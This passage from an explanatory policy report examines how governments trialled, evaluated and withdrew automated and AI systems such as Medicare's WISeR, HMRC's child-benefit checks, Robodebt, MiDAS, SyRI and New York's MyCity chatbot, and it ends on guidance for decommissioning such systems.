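The Department for Work and Pensions did survey a comparison group. Its *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) describes a six-month trial with 3,549 staff, of whom 1,716 answered the survey of users. The estimated saving was 19 minutes a day, and 73% reported better work (Markson, *Copilot trial*, 2026). Smith's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* notes that the department did not hand out licences at random or take measurements before the trial,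 and that it again relied on what staff reported. If the licences went to people who already worked quickly, the comparison would overstate Copilot's effect. Statistical adjustment can allow for recorded differences between the groups, such as grade, but can hardly allow for differences in enthusiasm.

### Medicare's test of AI-assisted approvals

Medicare, the US federal health insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled, is running a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in which mistakes can leave patients in pain. Traditional Medicare seldom requires prior authorisation, which means approval before a treatment. Since January 2026, patients in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have needed it for 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge,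 hired six private companies to review the requests and invited them to use AI. A clinician must review every denial. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, cites an estimate that the trial affects 6.4 million people.

HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026) reported that CMS said it had picked the states partly because they could be compared with others. The first study, by the health researchers Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, appeared in October 2026 and is summarised in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). It compared the six states with the rest of the country over the two years before the launch and the six months after it. The study's method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change elsewhere from the change in the trial states. If injections in a trial state fell from 700 a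 month to 600 while those in other states fell from 700 to 690, the trial's estimated effect would be a fall of 90 a month.

Steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the rest of the country, and the other services on the list fell by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reported no significant change in services that did not yet need approval, so a general decline in treatment is unlikely to explain these reductions. Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* reported that the effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to about 9% in the second. An evaluation that ended in March would therefore have overstated the effect over the next three months.

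#### Whether the missing care was needed

Neprash said the study could not establish whether the care patients missed was wasteful or necessary. The trial's success depends on which it was, because treatment and spending would also fall if the companies refused requests at random.

CMS has measured harm to patients before, in a test of prior authorisation for repeated ambulance journeys. According to the trial's Federal Register notice (2025), that test found no rise in emergency care, hospital admissions or deaths. Those measures suit kidney patients who need transport to dialysis, because missing dialysis soon puts them in hospital, but they would not detect most of the harm from a refused back injection, which leaves the patient in pain at home. To detect that harm, CMS could ask patients about their pain some months later and have independent doctors judge a random sample of requests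 without knowing which ones the companies had refused.

The study also cannot isolate the effect of AI, because patients in the other states need no approval for these services. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of prior authorisation and AI. A third group, whose requests clinicians handled without AI, would show whether the software makes better or worse decisions than clinicians, or only makes them faster.

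It is unclear what system the trial was testing in its first months. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, according to records obtained by EFF, a digital-rights group that is suing CMS for information about the trial. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that in Arizona, the company Zyter had sent no decision letters by late February. One request waited 83 days for an answer that was due within three. Some of the early fall in treatment may therefore reflect backlogs rather than judgements about patients, which would fit the fading effect on injections.

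#### Who gains from a refusal

The companies earn a share of the spending that Medicare avoids. They lose the payment for a refusal only if the patient appeals and wins. CMS also scores their timeliness and accuracy, but a low score reduces their payment by only 5–10%, according to records EFF released. Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. These figures do not prove that the refusals were wrong, since CMS chose services it considered prone to waste. But a company paid this way should not supply the main evidence on whether its refusals were right.

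CMS supervised the companies. Between January and March it wrote to four of the six about backlogs, missing paperwork or patterns of denials, and it threatened to withhold Innovaccer's pay. By law, CMS must also end or change such a test unless it expects the test to save money without harming care, or to improve care without costing more. This requirement resembles the new rule on probation, except that CMS judges its own programme.

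WISeR is due to end on 31 December 2031, but some members of Congress have already tried to end it sooner. In June 2026 a House committee approved a ban on funding it, in a bill that later stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. Both votes came before the first study of the results. The current funding law expires on 11 December 2026, so Congress may decide again whether to continue WISeR long before anyone knows what happened to the patients whose requests the companies refused.

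### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam stopped its trial of Smart Check because of the results. The city had built this machine-learning model to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. It learned from past cases and used 15 data points about each applicant. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the city chose a type of model that people can interpret, brought in academics and consultants, and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project.

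The first tests showed bias against migrants and men, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. The developers corrected it by reweighting the data, so that some past cases counted more than others when the model learned. The City of Amsterdam then stated in its public register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost every sensitive characteristic, and that it was better than staff at telling which applications deserved investigation.

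When the city then tried the model on real applications, the bias returned, but this time the model unfairly singled out women and Dutch nationals. The city abandoned the model after finding it neither fair nor effective enough, the Pulitzer Center reported.

One plausible reason is that reweighting corrects an imbalance in a particular set of old cases. If this year's applicants differ from those in the old cases, the same correction can be too strong for one group and too weak for another, which further work on the old cases would not have revealed.

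The Smart Check trial succeeded even though the system failed. The city had announced beforehand that it would use the pilot to decide whether the new method was better for residents, and it accepted the negative result despite years of work. It also gave journalists several versions of the model and data on how the model had scored real applicants, so outsiders could check the city's conclusion. The trial did put applicants at risk, because a wrong flag could expose a blameless person to an investigation. The city could have reduced this risk by first scoring live applications without showing anyone the scores. That would have revealed which groups the model flagged most, though not which flags were right.

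### A safeguard that disappeared after the pilot

The opposite happened at the UK tax authority, HMRC, where a pilot succeeded but the rollout did damage. HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families and wanted to find claimants who had moved abroad without telling it. Computers compared its list of claimants with the Home Office's records of international travel and picked out people who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. HMRC says staff, not software, decided whether to suspend each payment. The system used data matching, not machine learning, but an agency can make the same mistake with any system that selects people for checks.

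The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes the pilot, which ran from March to December 2024. HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The travel records had known faults, such as listing people who had booked a flight and then cancelled, so experienced staff checked each match against PAYE, the payroll tax system, before contacting anyone. They dropped claimants who were evidently still working in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC then opened 3,656 enquiries, suspending the payment in each case, and judged 61% of the claimants ineligible. It estimated that the full programme would return £14 for every £1 spent.

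In the rollout, which began in August 2025, HMRC suspended 23,794 claimants' payments without doing the PAYE check first. It had moved the check to the end of the process because experienced staff were not available in time and it thought the check too complicated for their temporary replacements. A minister gave Parliament a less specific reason, that HMRC had removed the check "to streamline the process" (Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026)).

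HMRC also lengthened the letter it sent to claimants who had travelled to most European countries, from six pages in the pilot to 14 pages with more than 70 questions. The matching covered absences over the past five years instead of 12 months, a change HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had started. As a result, some claimants had to account for absences from before their child was born.

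The latest results are in a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026). By late July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of the claimants as eligible and found about 9,300, or 39%, ineligible. In Northern Ireland, where people often fly out and return across the land border from Ireland, 744 of the 826 claimants were eligible.

If the pilot's 61% had held, about 9,300 eligible families would have temporarily lost their payments, some 5,000 fewer than actually did. When HMRC brought back a simplified PAYE check that autumn, it automatically restored 5,327 payments. The lack of a PAYE check does not explain the whole difference. HMRC also began to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which probably let some ineligible claimants through. The pilot's figure may also have been too high, because HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply,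 and some of them may have been eligible.

#### Approval for a different procedure

HMRC needed permission to continue after the pilot. The law under which the Home Office shared the data requires a pilot first, and a cross-government board reviewed the results before recommending wider use. But the board's job was to approve the data sharing, not what HMRC did with the data afterwards. At a workshop in May 2025, two months before the final approval, HMRC staff decided to drop the early PAYE check, and they did not tell the board. The process HMRC went on to use was therefore different from the one tested in the pilot.

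An approval should therefore list the steps that produced the result and who carried them out. Changing a step would not always require a new pilot. HMRC could have run the new procedure on a few hundred of the pilot's matches, for which it already knew the answers, and counted how many eligible people the procedure would have cut off.

#### The harm that HMRC did not count

The pilot had already suspended payments to about 1,400 eligible families, who made up 39% of its enquiries. HMRC saw the results as support for suspending payments immediately, because the share of ineligible claimants was higher than in its other checks. It measured the money saved and the number of ineligible claims, but did not directly measure what happened to eligible people. In 2026 it still could not tell the auditors how long, on average, families had waited for their payments to resume.

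HMRC did count telephone calls, which rose from 132 in the week of 15 September 2025 to 2,156 in the week of 13 October. By then HMRC knew it had to act, but the following week it opened 5,240 new enquiries, more than in any other week, and it kept opening them until the end of the month. It corrected the process within two to four weeks of noticing the problems, which is quick for a large public body. If HMRC had set a limit in advance, such as pausing if weekly calls passed 1,000, it would have stopped new suspensions in early October.

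HMRC restarted the programme in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. It brought back the early PAYE check, gave claimants a month to reply before suspending payments, and had staff check the quality of every case. HMRC has found an ineligible claimant in almost half of the first 650 or so completed enquiries. Marks expects the programme to save less than the £350 million originally forecast.

### Writing the terms of a trial

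Suppose that Ana's agency is about to try out the model that selected her claim for review. Before the trial it could write down the following terms:

- The model selects 1,000 claims for review, and the agency draws another 1,000 at random. Reviewers do not know which are which.
- The agency counts the errors found in each group. It also counts the people with correct claims who had to go through a review, and how many days each of them waited for money.
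- Reviews stop if more than 20 people with correct claims wait over two weeks for a payment.
- An outside body analyses the results and may publish them without the agency's consent.
- The permission expires after a year, and covers only the version of the model, the cut-off, the letters and the level of staffing used in the trial.

The trial includes a randomly selected group because reviewers will find some errors in any set of cases. If 15% of the model's selections contain errors and 14% of the random ones do, the model has barely improved on random selection, even if the reviews recover a lot of money.

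Stopping conditions need care because early results can mislead. In HMRC's monthly figures, only 8% of completed enquiries had ended in a finding of ineligibility in November 2025, but 41% had by February. Eligible people tend to answer quickly, while those who have moved abroad may never reply. An agency that applied a limit to the November figure would have abandoned the programme for the wrong reason. Agencies should compare cases at the same age, for example by counting how many claimants proved their eligibility within six weeks in the pilot and in the rollout. A limit on harm, such as the number of people waiting for money, does not have this problem and can apply from the first day.

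Hiring an outside evaluator is the most expensive of these terms, and not every trial needs one. The Department for Business and Trade's own evaluation team reported that Copilot had not demonstrably raised productivity, so internal evaluators can report poor results. This may be harder when the treasury has already counted the savings, as it had with child benefit. The agency should at least publish its measures before the trial begins. Otherwise, if it finds no gain in output, it can report job satisfaction instead.

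### What a good trial still misses

A trial with all these features can still miss a harm that is rare or confined to a small group. Northern Ireland accounted for about 3.5% of the enquiries in HMRC's rollout. At the same share, the pilot would have included fewer than 130 people from there. That was enough to notice that most of them were eligible, but only if somebody had looked at Northern Ireland separately. The agency has to look for rarer problems during the rollout, which is a good reason to expand in stages and make complaints easy to lodge.

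Staff may also work differently because they know somebody is watching. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect, after experiments at a factory near Chicago in the 1920s in which output supposedly rose whenever managers changed the lighting. When the economists Steven Levitt and John List reanalysed the original data in 2011, they found only slight signs of the effect, so an agency should not assume it is large. It is still a reasonable worry for reviewers, because their main fault is inattention. HMRC's results improved during a period when someone checked every case and telephoned claimants, and the improvement may not last now that the work is routine. An agency can check whether such an improvement has lasted by re-deciding a random sample of cases a year later, without telling staff which ones.

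Trials that rely on volunteers may overstate how much the average employee would get out of an AI system. Most of the Department for Business and Trade's Copilot licences went to people who had asked for them and were presumably willing to learn how to use the software.

The supplier may also have changed the model by the time the agency decides. The Department for Work and Pensions published its Copilot evaluation in January 2026, ten months after the trial ended, and language models had improved a great deal by then. The quality of the slides Copilot made in 2024 is now a poor guide to what it can do. The finding that saving time does not automatically lead to more finished work may last longer, because it depends on how offices are organised. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reported that some companies in the Medicare trial were still adding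 features in the spring. Even a single year's results will therefore mix several versions of the software.

For a system that changes every few months, continuing part of the trial makes more sense than requiring the supplier to keep the model fixed until the evaluation is finished. A fixed model would become outdated, and the agency might have to keep using it despite known faults. The agency can keep sending a random share of cases to staff, as Engstrom and Ho proposed, and compare each new version's results with theirs. Under civil-service rules, a US federal employee who becomes a supervisor for the first time normally serves a new probation, because doing the old job well is limited evidence about the new one. An agency could likewise treat a major change of model as a new appointment and give the new model a short trial.

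## Systems that governments removed

Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check during its trial. Public bodies that abandon a system usually do so later, judging by the broadest count of such cases. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the US had paused or cancelled. The team, from the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, asked experts in each country for examples and searched news reports and official documents, then studied 12 cases closely and interviewed 23 people.

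In 18 of the 61 cases, a public body had banned or suspended a technology, often facial recognition, apparently before using it. Of the other 43 cases, three ended while an agency was developing the system, nine after a pilot, and 31 after the agency had put the system into use.

### Reasons for the cancellations

Redden and colleagues recorded every factor that contributed to a cancellation, so one case can count several times. The main factors were:

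| Factor | Cases |
|---|---|
| Doubts within government about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical reporting | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Concern within government about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by an official body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |

An official can come to doubt a system by measuring its errors or by reading about them in a newspaper. The top category doesn't separate the two, so its 31 cases don't show how good agencies are at spotting their own failures. Nine of the 19 cases under "legal action" were city councils passing bans. People whom the systems had harmed, unions and civil liberties groups brought most of the lawsuits.

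Of the 31 systems already in use, 17 had attracted critical press coverage, and 18 ended because of an official review or a legal challenge. Official reviewers and journalists usually criticised the same systems, so it is hard to say whether the reviewers or the journalists mattered more.

Few governments published lists of their systems at the time, so the 61 cancellations could be a large or tiny share of the total. The method also favours cases that somebody wrote about. An agency that lets a contract lapse because staff never liked the software issues no press release, and few experts will hear of it. The search ended in September 2020, before agencies had begun to deploy language models for public use.

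A later study, *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), analyses 40 cases from both companies and governments. It finds that campaigns against a system tend to pass through six phases, from the system's discovery to its "death". But it defines abandonment as a decision to discontinue a harmful system, "usually due to calls from below", so it offers little information about systems that agencies drop because they are useless. The US inventories list a little over 320 retired uses, whether or not anyone complained about them, but do not give the reasons they were retired.

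### Five removals

#### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Among other tasks, it checked for fraud using fixed rules, not machine learning. It compared the weekly earnings that claimants reported with employers' wage records, which covered a whole quarter. If the two seemed to conflict, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person no longer used. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, the system could issue a fraud finding without any staff member reading the file. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, plus interest.

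Many of the conflicts were false because the system could spread a quarter's earnings evenly over its 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost the job, and correctly reported no earnings for the other eight. The system would assign $500 to every week and flag the person for hiding eight weeks of pay.

Claimants' lawyers and the United Auto Workers union gave an early public warning by suing in federal court in April 2015. That August the agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone, though it kept the MiDAS software for other work. When it later reviewed the old cases, it found that 85% of the roughly 40,000 findings the system had made without staff were wrong, as were 44% of the roughly 22,600 in which staff had taken some part. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure how much the staff helped.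 But the 44% error rate suggests that staff were a weak check on the system.

The agency refunded about $21 million. Claimants who had lost homes or gone bankrupt had to wait for the state's supreme court to rule in 2022 that they could seek damages. The state then settled for another $20 million.

#### Australia's Robodebt

Australia began to use a similar calculation in July 2015, a month before Michigan stopped. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It too followed a fixed rule, which divided a person's annual income from tax records equally among the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 between July and December and then claimed benefits until June would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and so to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

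Averaging gives the right answer for someone like Ana, whose pay is steady all year, but it fails for people whose work stops and starts, who are the most likely to claim benefits for part of a year. The scheme also made them prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

The first documented warning came in December 2014, before the launch, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not comply with social security law. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the proposal to cabinet had concealed the problem. Claimants and journalists began to publicise false debts in December 2016, after the government had automated and greatly expanded the scheme. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The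 tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants could not cite the ruling.

Legal aid lawyers took the matter to the Federal Court in 2019. The government reduced their first client's debt to zero before the hearing, which left the court with little to decide. That November, the government conceded a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and stopped relying on averaging alone. The second case mattered because an agency can keep an unlawful system running for everyone else if it can settle with anyone who sues.

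The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government refunded about A$751 million and cancelled the remaining debts. It paid A$112 million in a 2020 settlement and agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

Redden and colleagues recommend that an agency planning a new system explain publicly how it has addressed the failures of similar systems. Australian officials could not have learned much from Michigan in July 2015, but by the time they expanded Robodebt in 2016, Michigan had stopped and state auditors had published criticism.

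#### The Dutch childcare-benefit model

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a trained model to score applications for childcare benefit. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores without knowing the reasons for those scores. For part of the time the model was in use, one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Investigators often treated small mistakes as fraud and demanded a whole year's benefit back, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros.

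The early warnings were about how the authority treated parents, because hardly anyone outside it knew about the model. In 2017 one of its legal advisers wrote that it had acted wrongly in a case where it stopped payments to about 300 families. The national ombudsman published a critical report on the case that August. The authority had selected those families because it suspected their childminding agency, not because of the model's scores. Two journalists, from the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, pursued the story from 2018, with help from members of parliament and the parents' lawyer.

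The authority had stopped using the model by July 2020, when the Dutch data protection regulator found that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021. It promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, and tens of thousands have qualified.

Removing the model earlier would have spared some families an investigation, but staff would still have reclaimed a full year's benefit over a missing signature, the practice that did most of the financial damage. Inquiries into a model therefore also need to examine what staff do to the people it selects.

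#### SyRI

SyRI (System Risk Indication), a separate Dutch system, combined government records on matters such as work, tax, housing and debt to flag residents of chosen neighbourhoods for possible benefit or tax fraud. The state told the court that SyRI used a simple decision tree rather than a self-learning model, but the court could not verify this because the state would not reveal how the system worked.

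SyRI also drew warnings before it was launched. In 2014 the data protection regulator and the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, both objected that the draft rules let the state combine too much data, but the government went ahead. A group of civil rights organisations sued in 2018, and a trade union and two well-known writers joined them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, and the government did not appeal.

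The claimants did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone, which made the case easier to win. It also meant that the ruling did not establish an error rate or award compensation.

#### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to explain regulations to business owners. It used a language model on Microsoft's cloud service. In March 2024 two news organisations, The Markup and The City, reported on its answers. The chatbot said that businesses could refuse cash, which city law forbids, and misstated the minimum wage, according to TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York's 'functionally unusable' business*. It also said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, according to VICE's *NYC’s New Mayor Is Killing the City’s Faulty, Sketchy Chatbot*.

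Mayor Eric Adams defended the chatbot and promised to make it "the best chatbot system on the globe". The city added a warning not to rely on it for legal advice and limited the questions it would answer. These changes reduced the risk by making the chatbot less useful, since an owner who had to check every answer with a lawyer gained little by asking. TechRadar reported that the chatbot continued to give harmful answers.

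Zohran Mamdani became mayor on 1 January 2026. Four weeks later, at a press conference about a $12 billion budget gap, he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. He presented it as an example of waste, and the saving would close about 0.004% of the gap. The website now displays a notice that the beta test has ended. The test lasted more than two years, and the city knew about the errors for most of that time.

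#### Dates, errors and compensation

| System | First documented warning | End of use | Time between | Errors found | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, automatic fraud findings | April 2015, lawsuit | August 2015 | 4 months | 85% of findings made without staff | About $21 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement |
| Robodebt | December 2014, internal legal advice | November 2019 | 4 years 11 months | At least A$1.76 billion claimed unlawfully from about 433,000 people | About A$751 million in refunds; settlements of A$112 million and A$475 million |
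| Dutch childcare-benefit model | 2017, internal memo and ombudsman, about the treatment of parents | By July 2020 | Up to about 3 years | No overall rate; unlawful use of nationality | At least €30,000 per wronged parent |
| SyRI | 2014, objections to the draft rules | February 2020 | More than 5 years | No rate; breach of the right to private life | None |
| MyCity | March 2024, press tests | Early 2026 | About 22 months | Examples of unlawful advice, no overall rate | None reported |

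The delays depend heavily on which warning counts as the first. MiDAS has the shortest delay because nobody made a well-documented public complaint in its first 18 months, although it was already accusing thousands of people. Robodebt's delay would fall to just under three years if it were counted from the press reports of December 2016.

Warnings from legal advisers did little to speed up removal either. Government lawyers and the Council of State objected to systems before any citizen had complained, and each of those systems then lasted about five years. The lawyers and the Council could only advise, and officials were free to ignore their advice.

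### Inspectors and regulators, 2025 and 2026

Several recent removals followed checks by official bodies, and in some of them no newspaper had exposed the fault first.

The Dutch probation services used a statistical tool called OxRec to estimate whether suspects and offenders would commit another crime, based on characteristics such as age, sex and drug use. They used it about 44,000 times a year when advising prosecutors and judges. In February 2026 the justice inspectorate reported that the software had contained serious faults since its introduction in 2018. The formulas for prisoners and suspects had been swapped, and some of the numbers in the calculations were wrong. Metro's *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan* (2026) reported that the risk estimate may have been wrong in about a quarter of the advice.

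Most of the errors made people look less dangerous than they were, particularly drug users and people with severe mental illness. This may help explain why the faults lasted so long, since a defendant has no reason to appeal a score that is too low and the public cannot see it. Important settings also came from Swedish prisoner data that was 16 to 24 years old, according to *Inspectie berispt reclassering om algoritme over recidivekans*, an ANP news agency report in Welingelichte Kringen.

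Staff could disregard OxRec, but an internal podcast told them that their judgement without it was as reliable as tossing a coin. The inspectorate feared that staff trusted the tool too much, but did not investigate how many of the wrong scores probation officers or judges had followed.

Simple monitoring could have caught both problems. A tester who worked out a few scores by hand from the correct formulas would have found the swap on the first day. A yearly comparison of predictions with actual reconvictions would have shown that the tool underestimated risk. The inspectorate advised the services to repair OxRec quickly or stop using it, and they suspended it, as Welingelichte Kringen's *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V* reported. The inspectorate will check their progress every six months.

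#### Denmark's intelligence service

PET, Denmark's domestic intelligence service, shut down an AI system because of security problems. The case became public in mid-2026 through an inspection report by TET, the body that oversees the intelligence services. Accounts differ on who made the decision. The headline of *Tilsyn stengte KI-system hos dansk politis e-tjeneste* (Støyva, 2026) says the overseer closed the system, whereas HeadTopics' *AI-system nedlukket hos PET efter TET-kontrol* says PET did. The system had stored personal data that employees could retrieve by prompting it, according to a Danish social media post quoted in PulseAugur's *Danish intelligence agency PET shuts down AI system over data leak risks*.

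If that description is right, an accuracy check would have missed the fault, because the system could reveal the data while answering every question correctly. Outsiders would also have been unlikely to find it, because an intelligence service does not send decision letters to the people it keeps files on, and journalists cannot test its software as they tested MyCity. An overseer with access is therefore almost the only outside check.

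The body that supervises the Dutch intelligence services has complained that the services keep no central overview of their AI, which makes it hard to judge whether they follow the rules, according to Joop's *Inlichtingendiensten AIVD en MIVD gebruiken ongecontroleerde AI*.

#### Closed cases without a ruling

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, began using a machine-learning model in 2013 to choose which benefit claims to investigate. The claims were for payments to parents who stay at home with a sick child. In November 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* revealed that the model wrongly flagged women and people with foreign backgrounds, low incomes or no degree more often than others. The agency replied that the system complied fully with Swedish law. The data protection regulator, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025, and the agency withdrew the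 model during the inquiry. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reported that IMY then closed the case because any risks had ceased.

The withdrawal protected future claimants faster than a full inquiry and an appeal might have. But the regulator never ruled on the model's 12 years of use, so a parent who believes the model led to an unjustified investigation has no official finding to rely on. Australia's government similarly avoided a ruling when it cancelled the debt of the first person to challenge it. A regulator could accept such a withdrawal and still finish its inquiry into past use.

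Försäkringskassan said it had stopped in order to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act, and that it now received absence data from employers. If an employer reports that a parent worked on a day they claimed for, the agency has direct evidence about that claim and much less need to predict who might cheat.

Finland's benefits agency, Kela, ran a pilot until autumn 2025 in which software searched its files for anomalies and staff were to decide what to do about them. Demokraatti's *Yle* (2026) reports that the public broadcaster Yle found Kela had ended the pilot because there was no settled case law on such searches and it did not want to be the first to test the limits. The news came out several months after the pilot ended. The potential gain was modest, because the misuse that Kela detected in 2025 amounted to about 0.05% of the benefits it paid.

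#### Data security

Governments also restrict AI systems that work well. The US government removed Anthropic's models after a dispute with the company. In 2026 the Swedish Government Offices, which house the country's ministries, blocked ChatGPT and Claude on work computers because staff might paste confidential information into them. Selected staff can still use both through an approved internal platform. TVN24's *Popularne modele AI na liście niebezpiecznych narzędzi. Urzędnicy dostali zakaz* traces the decision to a review at the Swedish transport administration. Computertrends' *Švédská vláda blokuje ChatGPT a Claude na služebních počítačích* reported that the review had found staff putting sensitive information into ten AI tools. In this case a public body's own review led to action, though it examined what employees typed and not the quality of the answers.

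### Systems still in use despite a challenge

France's family-benefits fund, CNAF, has used a statistical score since about 2010 to choose which households to inspect. The score runs from zero to one and estimates the risk that a file contains an error leading to an overpayment. The model was trained on the results of earlier inspections. In November 2023 the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net published the code of older versions of the model, obtained through freedom-of-information requests. A low income, unemployment and certain combinations of work and disability benefit raised the score.

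The fund replies that the score only selects files, that staff carry out the inspections, and that the model targets mistakes, not types of people. This is partly right, because people with unstable incomes have to report changes more often, so their files probably do contain more errors. But even an accurate model can repeatedly send inspectors to the same poor households, largely because the rules for their benefits are complicated. Simplifying those rules might prevent more errors than inspecting those households.

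In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the use of the score. They argue that it discriminates and that it processes far more personal data than its purpose justifies. The court had not ruled by the end of 2025, and the score remained in use. The claimants can make little use of the AI Act for now, because its postponed duties may not apply to an existing system like this one until August 2030. They therefore rely mainly on data protection and discrimination law, which the Dutch regulator also used against the childcare-benefit model.

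Sweden's employment service was also still using a disputed system when IMY opened an inquiry into it. The system is a statistical tool that helps staff decide which jobseekers may join a support programme. Omni's *Arbetsförmedlingens AI-system ska granskas* mentions earlier press reports that described it as a black box that nobody fully understood. IMY planned an on-site inspection at which the service would have to demonstrate the tool, with technicians, lawyers and managers there to answer questions. According to Dagens PS's *Kritiserade AI-algoritmen granskas*, inspectors planned to interview the caseworkers who use the tool in the weeks after the inspection, partly to find out whether staff really reviewed its results or whether it made the decision in practice.

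### Who notices a bad system

Routine monitoring did not end any of the five systems from Michigan, Australia, the Netherlands and New York. Lawyers and courts did most to stop MiDAS, Robodebt and SyRI. Journalists, politicians and a regulator exposed the Dutch tax authority's system, and MyCity lasted until New York elected a mayor who had no reason to defend it. An official inspection revealed OxRec's faults, but the inspectors came from outside the probation services.

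Agencies have acted on their own evidence more often before a full launch than after one. Amsterdam did so with Smart Check. Redden and colleagues also describe how police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg tried out PRECOBS, a system for predicting burglaries. The state invited outside researchers to evaluate it and then decided not to adopt it. Before launch, an agency can still present a bad result as a useful finding, whereas afterwards it has to admit that it has treated people wrongly and perhaps that it owes them money.

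#### How publicity distorts the count

Famous cases overrepresent removals caused by outside pressure, because that pressure also attracts publicity. Suppose that governments remove 100 systems, 80 because of their own monitoring and 20 because of outside pressure. A researcher who searches the press might find 18 of the 20, since journalists and courts leave a public record, but only eight of the 80. Outside pressure would then appear to explain 18 of 26 removals, or 69%, when the true figure was 20%.

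Nobody knows the real proportions. Official lists of AI uses could eventually supply them, but the lists do not yet include reasons for retirements. They are getting longer. In the US, 41 federal agencies reported AI uses in 2025, up from 21 in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*.

Some conclusions hold even if these cases are not typical. If 85% of MiDAS's automatic fraud findings were wrong, a random sample of five would have contained at least one false accusation more than 99.9% of the time. Either nobody at the agency took such a sample, or nobody acted on the result. In Australia, the department already had the relevant legal advice, so better measurement would not have been enough. Officials also needed a reason to act on bad news, but the government had already counted the expected savings in its budget.

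Researchers in Finland studied why such projects are hard to stop. They observed teams working on generative AI in public administration and identified nine justifications that kept projects going, often even when the tools did not work well, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration*. The teams appealed to several ideas of the common good. Citing an error rate does little to counter such an appeal, because a supporter can accept the figure and still believe that the next version will serve the public, which is much the same promise Adams made about MyCity.

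Redden and colleagues recommend public registers of government systems, and advocates want these registers to include audit results. Governments could also require agencies to state in the register why they retired a system and who first reported the problem. Homeland Security's entry for the Hurricane Score would then show whether ICE had checked seven years of predictions and found them poor, or had simply bought something else.

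## Taking a system out of service

An agency that decides to remove an AI system has to settle who can give the order, how the work will get done the next day, what the contract allows, which records to keep, which past decisions to reopen and whom to tell. Two official guides from NIST cover parts of this. The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST is revising, calls for procedures to phase out systems "safely and in a manner that does not increase risks", a provision that myctrl.tools' *GOVERN 1.7* reproduces. The other guide, a voluntary playbook, suggests actions.

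The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) requires an agency to write a plan that names each component it will shut down or reuse and explains why. The agency must also work out how the removal will affect its services, tell the people affected, keep the records that auditors may want, wipe the equipment and write a final report.

### Who can give the order

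Suspension is urgent and easy to reverse, so the official who watches the error rate should be able to order it alone. Permanent removal can usually wait for a senior decision. NIST's playbook, in the copy on myctrl.tools, advises organisations to regularly review the thresholds at which an incident triggers deactivation. Ana's agency might decide to stop automated refusals if staff find errors in more than 4% of a random sample. The manager would then not have to argue during an incident about what counts as serious.

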